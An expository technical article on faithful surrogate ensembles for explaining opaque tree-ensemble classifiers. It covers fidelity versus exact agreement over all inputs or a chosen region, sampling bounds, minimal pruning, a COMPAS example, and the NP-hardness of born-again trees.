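# Faithfulness of Simplified Surrogate Ensembles: Agreement with an Opaque Model Over All Inputs or Over a Chosen Region

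## What is a surrogate ensemble, and why is it used to explain an opaque model?

A surrogate ensemble is a small set of weighted models, usually decision trees, that people study in place of a larger, opaque model they cannot follow directly. In most research using exact methods, the opaque model is itself an ensemble of a few dozen to several hundred trees, trained on tabular data with one row for each loan applicant or patient and one column for each feature. The surrogate explains the opaque model only to the extent that the two make the same decisions, so it matters where they agree and what supports the claim that they do. A developer may require identical decisions on every possible input, or only inside a chosen region, such as the inputs that could plausibly occur.

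### Trees, votes and ties

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "grant" and "refuse". A decision tree does this through a chain of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number, the split threshold, and the outcome sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score for each class. Every route from the top of the tree to a leaf reads as an if-then rule. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, show a tree that predicts household income from answers to the 2022 General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, and four sentences state everything it does. (It predicts a number and not a class, but it reads the same way.)

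The single tree also predicts income rather badly. On respondents held out of the training data, it accounted for 28% of the variance, while an ensemble of 500 trees, each six comparisons deep, accounted for 55%. Ensembles are used because of gains like this. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) trained many trees on random resamples of the same data and combined them by vote. His 2001 random forests also restrict each split to a few randomly chosen features, which makes the trees differ more from one another. Boosting instead trains trees in sequence and gives extra weight to the examples that earlier trees misclassified, as Breiman's collaborator Cutler (2010) recounts in *Remembering Leo Breiman*.

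Both families reach a decision in the same way. Each tree, or learner, $m$ carries a weight $\alpha_m \ge 0$ and gives the input $x$ a score $h_m^{(c)}(x)$ for each class $c$. The ensemble's decision is the class with the largest weighted total, which Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, write as

$$H(x;\alpha)=\underset{c}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,h_m^{(c)}(x),$$

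where $M$ is the number of trees and argmax means "the class $c$ for which the sum is largest". In AdaBoost, a standard boosting method, and in Breiman's original forests every score is 0 or 1, so a tree's whole weight goes to one class. Other ensembles divide it among several. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision.

If two classes tie for the highest total, the formula doesn't determine a single class. Any fixed tie-breaking rule solves this, and *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) uses the class with the smallest index. Without such a rule, the ensemble has no definite decision on tied inputs, so nobody could prove that a second model makes the same decisions.

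A majority vote can obscure the rule an ensemble follows, even when each tree is readable. Suppose three trees of equal weight vote on loan applications by income alone: one approves above 30,000, one above 40,000 and one above 50,000. At least two vote to approve exactly when income exceeds 40,000, so the middle tree alone gives the same decision as all three on every input. The thresholds at 30,000 and 50,000 never change the outcome. Emine and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar three-tree ensemble, in which the second tree can replace the whole.

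Nobody can trace a prediction by eye through an ensemble with hundreds of trees and dozens of features. Liu and colleagues count 32,000 rules in their 500-tree ensemble, 64 for each tree. No single rule determines a prediction, because the output is a sum over all the trees. The paper also quotes Breiman, who introduced random forests, calling them "A+ predictors", giving them an "F" on interpretability, and describing the job of tracing the vote of 100 trees as "a Herculean task".

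Ensembles can also be hard for computers to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, generating explanations for an ensemble is intractable even when every member has constant size. Explanations are efficient to compute for a small ensemble of decision trees, but intractable for even a constant number of linear models. These results concern algorithms, not human readers, but they are a good reason to keep an ensemble of trees small.

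### Cells

Each threshold that a tree in the ensemble applies to a feature, such as income, marks a point on that feature's axis. Together, the marks from all the trees divide the input space into boxes, called the ensemble's cells. No threshold runs through a cell, so all inputs inside it follow the same route through every tree, receive the same scores and get the same decision.

A feature with $k$ thresholds has $k+1$ intervals. An ensemble with $k_j$ thresholds on feature $j$, for $p$ features, therefore has

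$$\prod_{j=1}^{p}(k_j+1)$$

cells, the partition on which Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, build their exact method. Ten thresholds on each of eight features give $11^8$ = 214,358,881 cells. A computer that checks a million cells a second gets through those in under four minutes. But 500 trees of depth six contain up to 31,500 splits, and if all their thresholds differed and were spread evenly over eight features, there would be about $6 \times 10^{28}$ cells. The same computer would need some two quadrillion years.

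The cells divide the infinite set of possible inputs into a finite number of groups, which makes it possible to prove agreement over every input. Except in small ensembles, there are too many cells to check one by one. A smaller model may be able to make the same decisions because neighbouring cells often share a decision. In the loan example, three thresholds make four cells, but the decision changes at only one of the boundaries.

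### What the small model is for

The obvious way to use a surrogate ensemble is to read it. An auditor can go through five short trees and see which features they test, at which values, and in what combination. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) measures the burden on the reader as the number of conditions that go into one prediction, which grows with every tree.

Surrogate ensembles are also used to compute counterfactual explanations and verify robustness. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. For example, a loan applicant might learn that 2,000 more in income would have secured the loan. Robustness verification checks whether any change below a given size could flip the decision. Both require a solver to search the input space while tracking the path through every tree. In the encoding that Akkerman and colleagues use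 for their own searches, each leaf of each tree needs one yes-or-no variable, so 500 trees of depth six need 32,000 variables and ten such trees need 640. However, an answer computed on the surrogate may not hold for the opaque model. If the opaque model decides differently at the proposed counterfactual, the applicant could earn the extra 2,000 and still be refused.

Much of the literature on small ensembles aims to save memory and time, which is a separate purpose from explanation. Emine and colleagues mention microcontrollers and smartphones, where a large forest can become a bottleneck. There the small model replaces the large one, and a few changed decisions may be tolerable as long as accuracy holds up. Yajima and Matsui point out that changed decisions can still cause problems, since workflows, fairness checks and advice to applicants may depend on the old ones. When the small model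 is used for explanation, the opaque model keeps making the decisions, and each disagreement is a false statement about it. A small ensemble that provably makes the same decision as the large one on every input can serve both purposes, because it can also replace the large one.

### From imitation to proof

The idea of a readable surrogate predates random forests. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) described Trepan, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Trepan uses the network only to label inputs. It first records the class the network assigns to each training example. In an ordinary tree, lower splits are based on fewer and fewer examples, so Trepan generates artificial inputs, drawing each feature from its distribution in the training data, until it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing each split.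 To decide which node to expand next, it multiplies the estimated fraction of inputs that reach each node by the estimated fraction of those on which the tree and network disagree, then picks the node with the largest product. In the experiments, trees could have at most 15 internal nodes.

On four data sets, these trees agreed with the network on between 85.7% and 95.9% of the test examples, a share that Craven and Shavlik call fidelity. For heart disease, fidelity was 94.1%, so the tree and the network disagreed on about one patient in seventeen, and the percentage does not show where in the input space those patients lie. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, as on a DNA data set where the tree classified about 87.6% of the examples correctly but agreed with the network on only 85.7%.

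Breiman came to the same idea through his work on ensembles. He liked the simple structure of single trees and, according to Cutler, was not ready to give up on them even though bagging predicted better. He and Nong Shang wrote a 1996 report on "born again trees", in which a single tree learns from manufactured data labeled by the ensemble.

Ten years later Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) presented model compression, which passes unlabelled data through a large ensemble and trains a small model on the ensemble's predictions. The technique is close to Breiman and Shang's, but the motive was different. They wanted models that could run on devices such as handheld computers and hearing aids, and their small model was a neural network, which is faster than an ensemble but no easier to understand. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the approach further in *Distilling the Knowledge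 in a Neural Network*, also to make deployment easier.

Statisticians extracted short, readable lists of rules from ensembles. For example, Liu and colleagues cut the 32,000 rules of the survey ensemble to ten, and the explained variance fell only from 55% to 50%. The ten rules are an impressive model of household income but a weaker account of the ensemble, because the procedure fits them to the incomes in the data, not to the ensemble's predictions. They are therefore not guaranteed to match what the ensemble would predict for a given household.

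None of these methods comes with a proof that the two models agree on untested inputs. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer provided the first such proof for tree ensembles in 2020, by constructing a single tree that makes the same decision as a given forest on every input. Emine and colleagues followed with exact pruning in 2024. In 2026, Yajima and Matsui, and separately Akkerman and colleagues, limited the guarantee to a region of the input space so that the ensembles could be smaller.

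In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) distinguish approximate surrogates, which they call empirical, from faithful ones. An approximate surrogate has to agree with the opaque model only on a finite set of instances. A faithful surrogate $g$ of an opaque model $h$ must satisfy $g(x) = h(x)$ for every $x$ in the domain of interest, which may be the whole input space or a part of it. In the loan example, suppose that none of a thousand applicants earns between 30,000 and 40,000. A tree that grants loans above 30,000 then matches the three-tree vote on all thousand, a fidelity of 100%, but disagrees with the vote on the next applicant, who earns 35,000. The tree is faithful only outside that income band. Faithfulness addresses one complaint of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that approximate surrogates add a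 further source of error. Whether a surrogate that makes identical decisions also gives the model's reasons is a separate dispute.

### Three ways to build one

Pruning keeps some of the existing trees, discards the rest and assigns new weights, so it is limited to the trees that training produced. Akkerman and colleagues therefore generate new trees before pruning, and in most of their runs on random forests the final ensemble consisted entirely of new trees. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer replace the whole ensemble with one tree, so the reader doesn't have to add up votes, though that tree is typically more complex than any of the originals. Vidal and Ferry classify pruning as model compression rather than surrogate modelling, because a pruned ensemble is still the same type of model. But it still serves as a surrogate for someone who reads it to understand the original.

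Much of this work relies on mathematical optimisation. A linear program is the problem of choosing numbers to minimise or maximise a weighted sum, subject to linear inequalities. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the numbers to be whole, often just 0 or 1. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in the instance's size, unless P = NP.

When pruning against a finite list of inputs, finding new weights with the smallest total is a linear program. Finding the fewest trees is a mixed-integer program, because it requires a keep-or-drop variable for each tree. Emine and colleagues prove that finding the smallest reweighted ensemble with identical decisions on the whole input space is NP-hard. NP-hardness describes the worst case, however, and solvers have improved in practice. Vidal and Ferry cite measurements showing that better algorithms and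 hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

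## What does it mean for a surrogate to agree with the model?

Before a solver can prove that a surrogate agrees with an opaque model, someone has to decide which inputs the agreement covers and what must match on them. Researchers use "faithful", "equivalent" and "high-fidelity" for requirements of very different strength, and a surrogate that meets one can fail another.

### Four demands

$H(x)$ is the opaque model's decision on an input $x$, $G(x)$ is the surrogate's decision, and $\mathcal X$ is the set of all possible inputs.

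*Sample agreement* covers a finite list of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$G(x_i)=H(x_i)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) bases its framework for explanation on the requirement that the surrogate reproduce every observation of the opaque model collected so far. This is stricter than common practice, which tolerates some error on the observed data, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on unobserved behaviour. A lookup table of past decisions would also meet the requirement, so it rules out little unless the surrogate must also be small.

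*Average agreement* concerns inputs drawn at random from a distribution $P$, and allows a mismatch rate of up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[G(x)=H(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon.$$

Fidelity on a test set estimates this probability. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, use the same quantity to study attackers who copy a model by querying it. The right $P$ depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a copy that makes the same mistakes on ordinary inputs would use the natural data distribution, while one who plans to fool the model with slightly altered inputs would use a distribution of such inputs.

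A surrogate's fidelity to a model can vary greatly with the input distribution. In the loan example, a surrogate that grants loans above 30,000 disagrees with the three-tree vote on incomes between 30,000 and 40,000. Under a uniform distribution from 0 to 200,000, the two agree on 95% of inputs. If a fifth of real applicants earn between 30,000 and 40,000, the two agree on only 80% of applicants. Published results can mix uniform and real distributions. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (Jiménez and Pujol, 2026) measures how well its copies match the original on uniform synthetic inputs, but measures accuracy on real test data.

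*Regional faithfulness* allows no mismatch at all inside a guarantee region $R$:

$$G(x)=H(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in R.$$

Akkerman and colleagues define their compression problem as finding the fewest learners that satisfy the equation on a region of interest. The region might contain the plausible inputs, or those for which the opaque model has a wide confidence margin.

*Whole-space faithfulness* extends the equation to every possible input:

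$$G(x)=H(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal X.$$

*Free Lunch in the Forest* defines "functionally identical" this way. Jagielski and colleagues also consider a stronger requirement, identical architecture and parameters, but only as a strawman, since many different networks compute the same function. A surrogate that met this requirement would also be useless for explanation, because it would be as opaque as the original model.

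### Which demands imply which

Whole-space faithfulness implies the other three. Regional faithfulness on $R$ implies sample agreement for any sample inside $R$, and faithfulness on any smaller region within it. It also puts a floor under average agreement:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[G(x)=H(x)\big]\ \ge\ P(R),$$

where $P(R)$ is the probability that a random input falls in $R$. Every input in $R$ is a match, and inputs outside may or may not be. Yajima and Matsui rely on this step. They draw $R$ so that a future input falls inside it with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the miscoverage level, and conclude that the two models decide alike with at least that probability.

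The reverse implications do not hold. Sample agreement doesn't guarantee average agreement, as the loan applicant earning 35,000 showed. Average agreement of 99.9% doesn't guarantee regional faithfulness, because the remaining 0.1% could lie inside $R$. Even if the mismatch rate is zero, the models can differ on inputs that never occur under $P$.

For tree ensembles, the two models' thresholds together divide the input space into cells, and within each cell the models agree everywhere or nowhere. If $P$ gives every cell a positive probability, a single mismatched cell makes the mismatch rate positive, so perfect average agreement is equivalent to faithfulness over the whole input space. Real data seldom meet this condition, because some cells combine feature values that cannot occur together.

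Exact and approximate agreement also behave differently when a model is simplified in stages. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) points out that strict equality is transitive, while approximate equivalence need not be. If a first surrogate disagrees with the opaque model on 1% of inputs and a second disagrees with the first on another 1%, the second may disagree with the opaque model on up to 2%. If each surrogate is instead guaranteed to match its predecessor exactly within some region, the second is certain to match the opaque model only where the two regions overlap.

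### Equal decisions and equal scores

All four formulas compare decisions, not the scores behind them. Researchers who verify neural networks distinguish agreement in scores from agreement in decisions. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines both on a given set of inputs. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* if, on every input in the set, their score vectors differ by less than $\varepsilon$, and *Top-1 equivalent* if the same class has the highest score in both.

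Two models with identical scores make the same decisions if they break ties in the same way, but models with nearly identical scores may not. If the scores for "grant" and "refuse" move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each changes by only 0.02 but the decision flips. If they move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, each changes by 0.39 and the decision stays the same. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) describes Top-1 equivalence as the more relaxed requirement, but neither requirement implies the other. Teuber and colleagues report networks that are ε-equivalent on a region without being Top-1 equivalent there.

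A surrogate whose scores are close to the opaque model's makes the same decision when the model's confidence margin is wide enough. If every score differs by less than $\varepsilon$, the gap between two classes shrinks by less than $2\varepsilon$, so the decision cannot change on any input where the margin is at least $2\varepsilon$.

Faithful pruning asks only for equal decisions. Take an input $x$ that the opaque model assigns to class $c$. For every other class $c'$, *Free Lunch in the Forest* requires the new weights $w_m$ to satisfy

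$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\big(h_m^{(c)}(x)-h_m^{(c')}(x)\big)>0.$$

A surrogate that makes the same decisions as the model must give the highest score to the same class, but the margin over the other classes can be larger or smaller. If a bank uses the model to decide on loans, someone who reads the surrogate can learn which loans the model grants, but not how close each decision was. If the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, or sends close cases to a clerk, the surrogate explains only part of how the bank uses the model.

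"Functionally equivalent" therefore means different things in different fields. Jagielski and colleagues treat a model's output as a list of class probabilities, so their functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity under every distribution and every measure of similarity. A functionally identical tree ensemble also has perfect fidelity under every distribution, but only for measures that depend on the decision alone.

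The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) cites 34 works that evaluate a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the opaque model's. Some count matching labels, others compute squared error or correlation between scores, and some restrict the comparison to a neighbourhood of one input. When one class is rare, researchers may also report fidelity for each class separately. Suppose an opaque model refuses 2% of loan applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone has 98% fidelity overall but 0% on the refusals, which are probably the decisions an auditor cares about most.

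### Fidelity to the model and accuracy on the truth

Unlike fidelity, accuracy compares the surrogate with the true outcome $y$, such as whether a borrower repaid:

$$\text{fidelity}=\Pr\big[G(x)=H(x)\big],\qquad \text{accuracy}=\Pr\big[G(x)=y\big].$$

When the two models make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by no more than their mismatch rate. High fidelity therefore keeps the surrogate's accuracy close to the original's. High accuracy guarantees much less about fidelity, because two models that are each right on 90% of inputs disagree on 20% if they err on different inputs. Yajima and Matsui saw this on a diabetes data set, where pruning methods designed to preserve accuracy did so but varied substantially in their fidelity to the original ensemble.

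Accuracy and faithfulness conflict wherever the opaque model is wrong, because an accurate surrogate should correct the model's mistakes, while a faithful one has to repeat them. A surrogate used to explain the model should repeat them. If a bank's model wrongly refuses a group of reliable borrowers, an auditor can discover this from a surrogate that also refuses them, but not from one that approves them.

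Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how much fidelity and accuracy can differ when models predict numbers. The test used data on medical insurance costs to compare a neural network, a linear model fitted to the costs, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for the other linear model. So despite its high fidelity, the surrogate predicted costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to them. Part of this result was inevitable, because least squares gives the best linear fit to the data it uses, and no linear surrogate can fit those data better.

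Eshbaugh's experiment on house prices is more revealing because it tested the same surrogate on different income groups. The network learned to predict Californian house prices from data on the middle 80% of the income distribution. The linear surrogate's fidelity, measured as the share of variance in the network's predictions that it accounted for, was about 65% in both this middle group and the top tenth. But the network's prediction error rose from 0.519 in the middle group to 0.927 in the top tenth, so the surrogate was less accurate than the network in the middle group and more accurate in the top tenth. In the bottom tenth, fidelity dropped to 29%, so a single overall figure would have hidden how poorly the surrogate describes the network for that group.

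### What a clean test sample can establish

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 new inputs independently from $P$ and finds no mismatch between surrogate and opaque model. Let $p$ be the true mismatch rate under $P$. A sample of $n$ inputs contains no mismatch with probability $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound, find the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

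For $n=1{,}000$ this gives 0.299%. Any higher mismatch rate would have produced at least one mismatch with more than 95% probability. The developer would need about three million inputs without a mismatch to lower the bound to one in a million.

The calculation fails if the developer used the same inputs to build the surrogate. A pruning method that forces agreement on 1,000 inputs will show no mismatches on them, even if the surrogate often disagrees with the model elsewhere. Choosing among several surrogates after seeing the results also weakens the bound. When Yajima and Matsui choose among eight surrogates on a separate sample, they account for this by dividing the 5% error allowance by eight, which raises the bound for 1,000 inputs with no mismatches from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

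With that correction, certifying a mismatch rate below 1% takes at least 505 inputs with no mismatches. Four of their twelve data sets have selection samples of only about 34 to 123 inputs, so even a perfect surrogate could not have passed on those. In the experiment, their rule fell back on the full ensemble for exactly four data sets.

A bound on the mismatch rate does not guarantee that the surrogate is right about any individual decision. If a bank handles a million applications a year, a mismatch rate of 0.3% could mean 3,000 wrong statements about its model, and the bound does not identify them. The errors could be concentrated in one group of people. Suppose the surrogate is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 0.2% of applicants. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would miss the group entirely about 13.5% of the time, since $0.998^{1000}\approx0.135$. The bound also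 holds only for inputs that follow $P$, so it no longer applies if next year's applicants differ from this year's.

Yajima and Matsui's experiments include surrogates that certainly disagree with the original model on some inputs but pass a sizeable test. On the FICO credit data set, they started with ensembles of 30 trees and computed the smallest reweighted ensemble that makes the same decision on every input. It had 22.2 trees on average over five splits of the data. When they required agreement only within a region meant to contain 95% of future inputs, the average fell to 14.8. Ensembles smaller than the minimum for all inputs must disagree with the original on at least one input, or the minimum would have been lower. Yet their fidelity was 100.0%, to one decimal place, on test sets of about 2,100 inputs.

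Some disagreements are much harder to find by random testing. Jagielski and colleagues construct neural networks for inputs whose features each take 256 values, as in an ordinary digital image. The output is zero except on at most one input in $256^k$, which is one in about 16.8 million when $k=3$. A surrogate that always returned zero would pass almost any random test.

Random testing is a particularly poor safeguard when people search the surrogate for an answer, as they do for counterfactual explanations, because the search selects an extreme input, where the surrogate may be wrong. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves a version of this for surrogates that rank candidates in scientific design. For any required average fit short of perfect, there is a surrogate that meets the requirement and still ranks the worst candidate first. Such a surrogate can copy the true scores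 of a very large pool, except that it gives the worst candidate the highest score. A search for the top candidate always selects this error, even though one error among a million barely changes the average.

Proving agreement requires ruling out a mismatch in every cell of the guarantee region, which sampling cannot do. Limiting the region doesn't make this easy in general. Teuber and colleagues prove that finding a Top-1 mismatch between two neural networks is NP-complete, even when linear inequalities confine the search to part of the input space.

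### A smaller region never needs a larger surrogate

Restricting the guarantee region does have one dependable effect on size. Fix the opaque model $H$ and a set $\mathcal G$ of permitted surrogates, for example all reweightings of the original trees. For a region $R$, let

$$F(R)=\{G\in\mathcal G:\ G(x)=H(x)\ \text{for every } x\in R\}$$

be the surrogates that are faithful on $R$, and let $N(R)$ be the number of learners in the smallest of them. The original ensemble is itself in $F(R)$, so a smallest one exists.

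Now take a smaller region $R'\subseteq R$. Any surrogate that matches $H$ on all of $R$ also matches it on $R'$. Therefore

$$F(R)\subseteq F(R'),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad N(R')\le N(R).$$

Shrinking the region where the surrogate must agree with the model only removes constraints. Every surrogate that was acceptable before is still acceptable, so the best one cannot get worse. Yajima and Matsui make the same argument for their method.

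Requiring agreement only over a chosen region, instead of all inputs, cannot increase the minimum surrogate size, but it may not reduce it either. On the Adult data set, limiting the guarantee to a region meant to contain 95% of future inputs left the average pruning rate at 21.3%, the same as for the whole input space. A smaller region could occasionally even produce a larger surrogate if the solver misses the true minimum because it stops early or minimises total weight instead of the number of trees. In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, the faster method, which minimises total weight, kept ten trees on one data set where the exact method kept nine.

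The set of permitted surrogates has to stay fixed as well. Adding new trees to the pool enlarges $\mathcal G$, which can also lower the minimum but never raise it. When Akkerman and colleagues generate new trees and restrict the region in the same run, the small size of the resulting surrogate doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Three learners and an impossible defendant

Yajima and Matsui examined the counterexamples that whole-space pruning must account for but their regional method can ignore. In one from COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, "prior offenses=0" and "prior offenses>3" were both true, which is impossible. A small ensemble built on the same two features shows how much such an input can limit pruning.

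Let $a=1$ mean "no prior offences" and $b=1$ mean "more than three prior offences". A person with one to three prior offences has $a=b=0$, and nobody can have $a=b=1$. Three learners of equal weight vote "low risk" or "high risk":

- $h_1$ votes low if $b=0$.
- $h_2$ votes low if $a=1$.
- $h_3$ always votes low.

| Prior offences | $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Decision | Vote gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
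| None | 1 | 0 | low | low | low | low | 3 |
| One to three | 0 | 0 | low | high | low | low | 1 |
| More than three | 0 | 1 | high | high | low | high | 1 |
| Impossible | 1 | 1 | high | low | low | low | 1 |

The ensemble decides "low risk" exactly when $a=1$ or $b=0$. A surrogate with non-negative weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ reproduces all four decisions only if the winning side has strictly more weight in each cell:

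$$\begin{aligned}
(a,b)=(1,0):&\quad w_1+w_2+w_3>0\\
(a,b)=(0,0):&\quad w_1+w_3>w_2\\
(a,b)=(0,1):&\quad w_1+w_2>w_3\\
(a,b)=(1,1):&\quad w_2+w_3>w_1
\end{aligned}$$

Try removing each learner in turn:

- Without $h_1$, $w_1=0$, and the second and third inequalities require both $w_3>w_2$ and $w_2>w_3$.
- Without $h_2$, $w_2=0$, and the third and fourth require both $w_1>w_3$ and $w_3>w_1$.
- Without $h_3$, $w_3=0$, and the second and fourth require both $w_1>w_2$ and $w_2>w_1$.

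Each case is a contradiction, so no two learners are enough. The cases allow either remaining weight to be zero, so they also rule out a single learner. The last three inequalities are the condition for three lengths to form a triangle, which requires all three to be nonzero. The minimum on the whole input space is therefore three learners.

This depends on counting a tie as a failure, as under the strict inequality in *Free Lunch in the Forest*. If ties counted as "low risk", $h_1$ and $h_2$ with equal weights would be enough. They would tie on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where the right answer is low risk, and vote the same way on the other two cells.

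Now drop the impossible cell. The fourth inequality disappears, and $h_1$ alone gives the right decision on the other three cells: low risk for up to three prior offences and high risk for more. The minimum falls from three learners to one, with no change for any person who could exist. On the impossible input $h_1$ disagrees with the ensemble, but no sample of real defendants, however large, could reveal this. (Whether $h_1$ also gives the ensemble's reasons is a separate question.)

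A different region can lead to a much worse result. Suppose the guarantee covers only the cells where the vote gap is above 1. This leaves $(a,b)=(1,0)$, the people with no prior offences, whom all three learners classify as low risk. Any one learner now meets the guarantee, including $h_3$, which classifies everyone as low risk. A solver that minimizes the number of learners may therefore return $h_3$ instead of $h_1$.

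Suppose half of all defendants have no prior offences, 30% have one to three and 20% have more than three. Then $h_1$ agrees with the ensemble on everyone, $h_3$ on 80% and $h_2$ on 70%, although all three have the same size and the same regional guarantee. An auditor who read $h_3$ as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the ensemble never classifies anyone as high risk. The guarantee would still be valid, because every input in its region gets the same decision and a surrogate that always returns that decision is faithful there. Checking which decisions occur inside the region would expose the problem before anyone relied on the surrogate.

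## Can one decision tree reproduce a whole forest exactly?

A single decision tree can always reproduce a forest exactly. To build it, we start with the forest's first tree, attach a copy of the second tree to each of its leaves, attach a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and continue to the last. Each input then passes through every original tree in turn, so each final leaf corresponds to one fixed set of votes and can be labelled with the forest's decision. The resulting tree can be very large. Ten trees of depth three, with eight leaves each, produce a tree of depth 30 with up to $8^{10}$ leaves, which is more than a billion.

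*Computing Affine Combinations, Distances, and Correlations for Recursive Partition Functions* (2015) gives an algorithm for merging trees exactly into one. It is intended mainly for measuring how much two trees differ, and the paper warns that merging many trees may produce one too large to comprehend. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer looked for the smallest single tree that reproduces a forest exactly. They considered three ways to minimise size: by depth (the largest number of comparisons on any route), by number of leaves, or by depth first, with the number of leaves breaking ties.

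The stacked tree proves an upper bound on depth. If $\Phi(h_m)$ is the depth of the forest's $m$-th tree, the shallowest exact tree $G^*$ satisfies

$$\Phi(G^*)\le\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Phi(h_m).$$

Some forests reach this bound. In one example, $d$ trees each test whether a different feature is at most 0, voting for class 0 if it is and class 1 otherwise. Another $d-1$ trees are single leaves that always vote for class 1. Class 0 wins only when all $d$ tests succeed, by $d$ votes to $d-1$, so a single tree must check all $d$ features before it can return class 0. The depths of the trees in the forest also sum to $d$. Forests trained on real data usually stay well below the bound.

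### Searching over boxes of cells

Because the forest's decision is constant within each cell, an exact tree only ever needs the thresholds that the forest already uses. The search works on boxes of neighbouring cells. Let $\Phi(B)$ be the depth of the shallowest tree that is exact on the box $B$. Splitting $B$ at threshold $l$ on feature $j$ gives a lower part $B_{jl}^-$ and an upper part $B_{jl}^+$, and

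$$\Phi(B)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if every cell in } B \text{ has the same decision,}\\[4pt] \displaystyle\min_{j,\,l}\Big\{1+\max\big(\Phi(B_{jl}^-),\,\Phi(B_{jl}^+)\big)\Big\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm uses dynamic programming. It starts from the box containing the whole input space and works down to single cells, which have depth zero. It stores the depth of each box it solves because different sequences of splits often lead to the same box.

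In this raw form the recursion would be hopelessly slow. With $k_j$ thresholds on feature $j$, for $p$ features, there are

$$\prod_{j=1}^{p}\frac{(k_j+1)(k_j+2)}{2}$$

boxes. Ten thresholds on each of eight features make $66^8$, or 360 trillion, boxes, far more than the number of cells. Testing whether all the cells in a box share a decision could also mean looking at every one of them.

The algorithm can solve the second problem by comparing two cells. Suppose it has split a box and found that both parts have depth zero. Each part then has a single decision throughout, so the algorithm only needs to compare one cell from each. If the decisions match, the whole box has depth zero. Otherwise, it has depth one.

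To avoid most of the boxes, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer use the fact that a smaller box never needs a deeper tree than a larger box containing it. (This is the same argument as for guarantee regions.) So for any split,

$$\max\big(\Phi(B_{jl}^-),\Phi(B_{jl}^+)\big)\ \le\ \Phi(B)\ \le\ 1+\max\big(\Phi(B_{jl}^-),\Phi(B_{jl}^+)\big).$$

After the algorithm evaluates one split, only two depths remain possible for the box. If the deeper part needs depth three, the box needs three or four. The algorithm tries further splits only to decide between these two depths, and it stops as soon as it rules one out.

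The same fact allows a binary search over the thresholds of a feature. Raising the threshold enlarges the lower part and shrinks the upper part, so the lower part's depth never falls and the upper part's depth never rises. If the lower part is at least as deep as the upper part, every higher threshold is at least as bad, and the algorithm can skip it. With ten thresholds, the algorithm tests at most four.

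In the three-tree loan example, the four cells have the decisions refuse, refuse, approve, approve. The binary search begins with the middle threshold, 40,000. Both cells below it are refusals and both cells above it are approvals, so each part has depth zero. Because the two parts have different decisions, the answer is depth one, with a single comparison at 40,000.

Binary search can't be used to minimise the number of leaves. That number depends on the sum of the two parts rather than their maximum, and when one term rises while the other falls, the lowest sum can occur at any threshold. The algorithm therefore has to try the thresholds one after another, which made it about 35 times slower on average in the experiments.

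### Why even checking a tree is hard

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* proves that the problem is NP-hard for all three measures of size. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", for example

$$(x_1\lor x_2\lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_1\lor\lnot x_2\lor x_4)\land(x_1\lor\lnot x_3\lor\lnot x_4).$$

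The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

A formula with $k$ clauses becomes a forest of $2k-1$ trees. The first $k$ trees represent one clause each. Each of these trees tests its clause's three variables and has eight leaves. The leaf that violates the clause votes FALSE, and the other seven vote TRUE. The remaining $k-1$ trees are single leaves that always vote FALSE. If an assignment satisfies every clause, TRUE wins by $k$ votes to $k-1$. If it violates any clause, TRUE gets at most $k-1$ votes and loses. The formula above becomes five trees, and setting $x_1$ to true and $x_2$ to false produces three votes for TRUE and two for FALSE.

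So the forest returns TRUE on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. The smallest exact tree is a single FALSE leaf if the formula has no solution, and contains a TRUE leaf otherwise. Anyone who could find that tree quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

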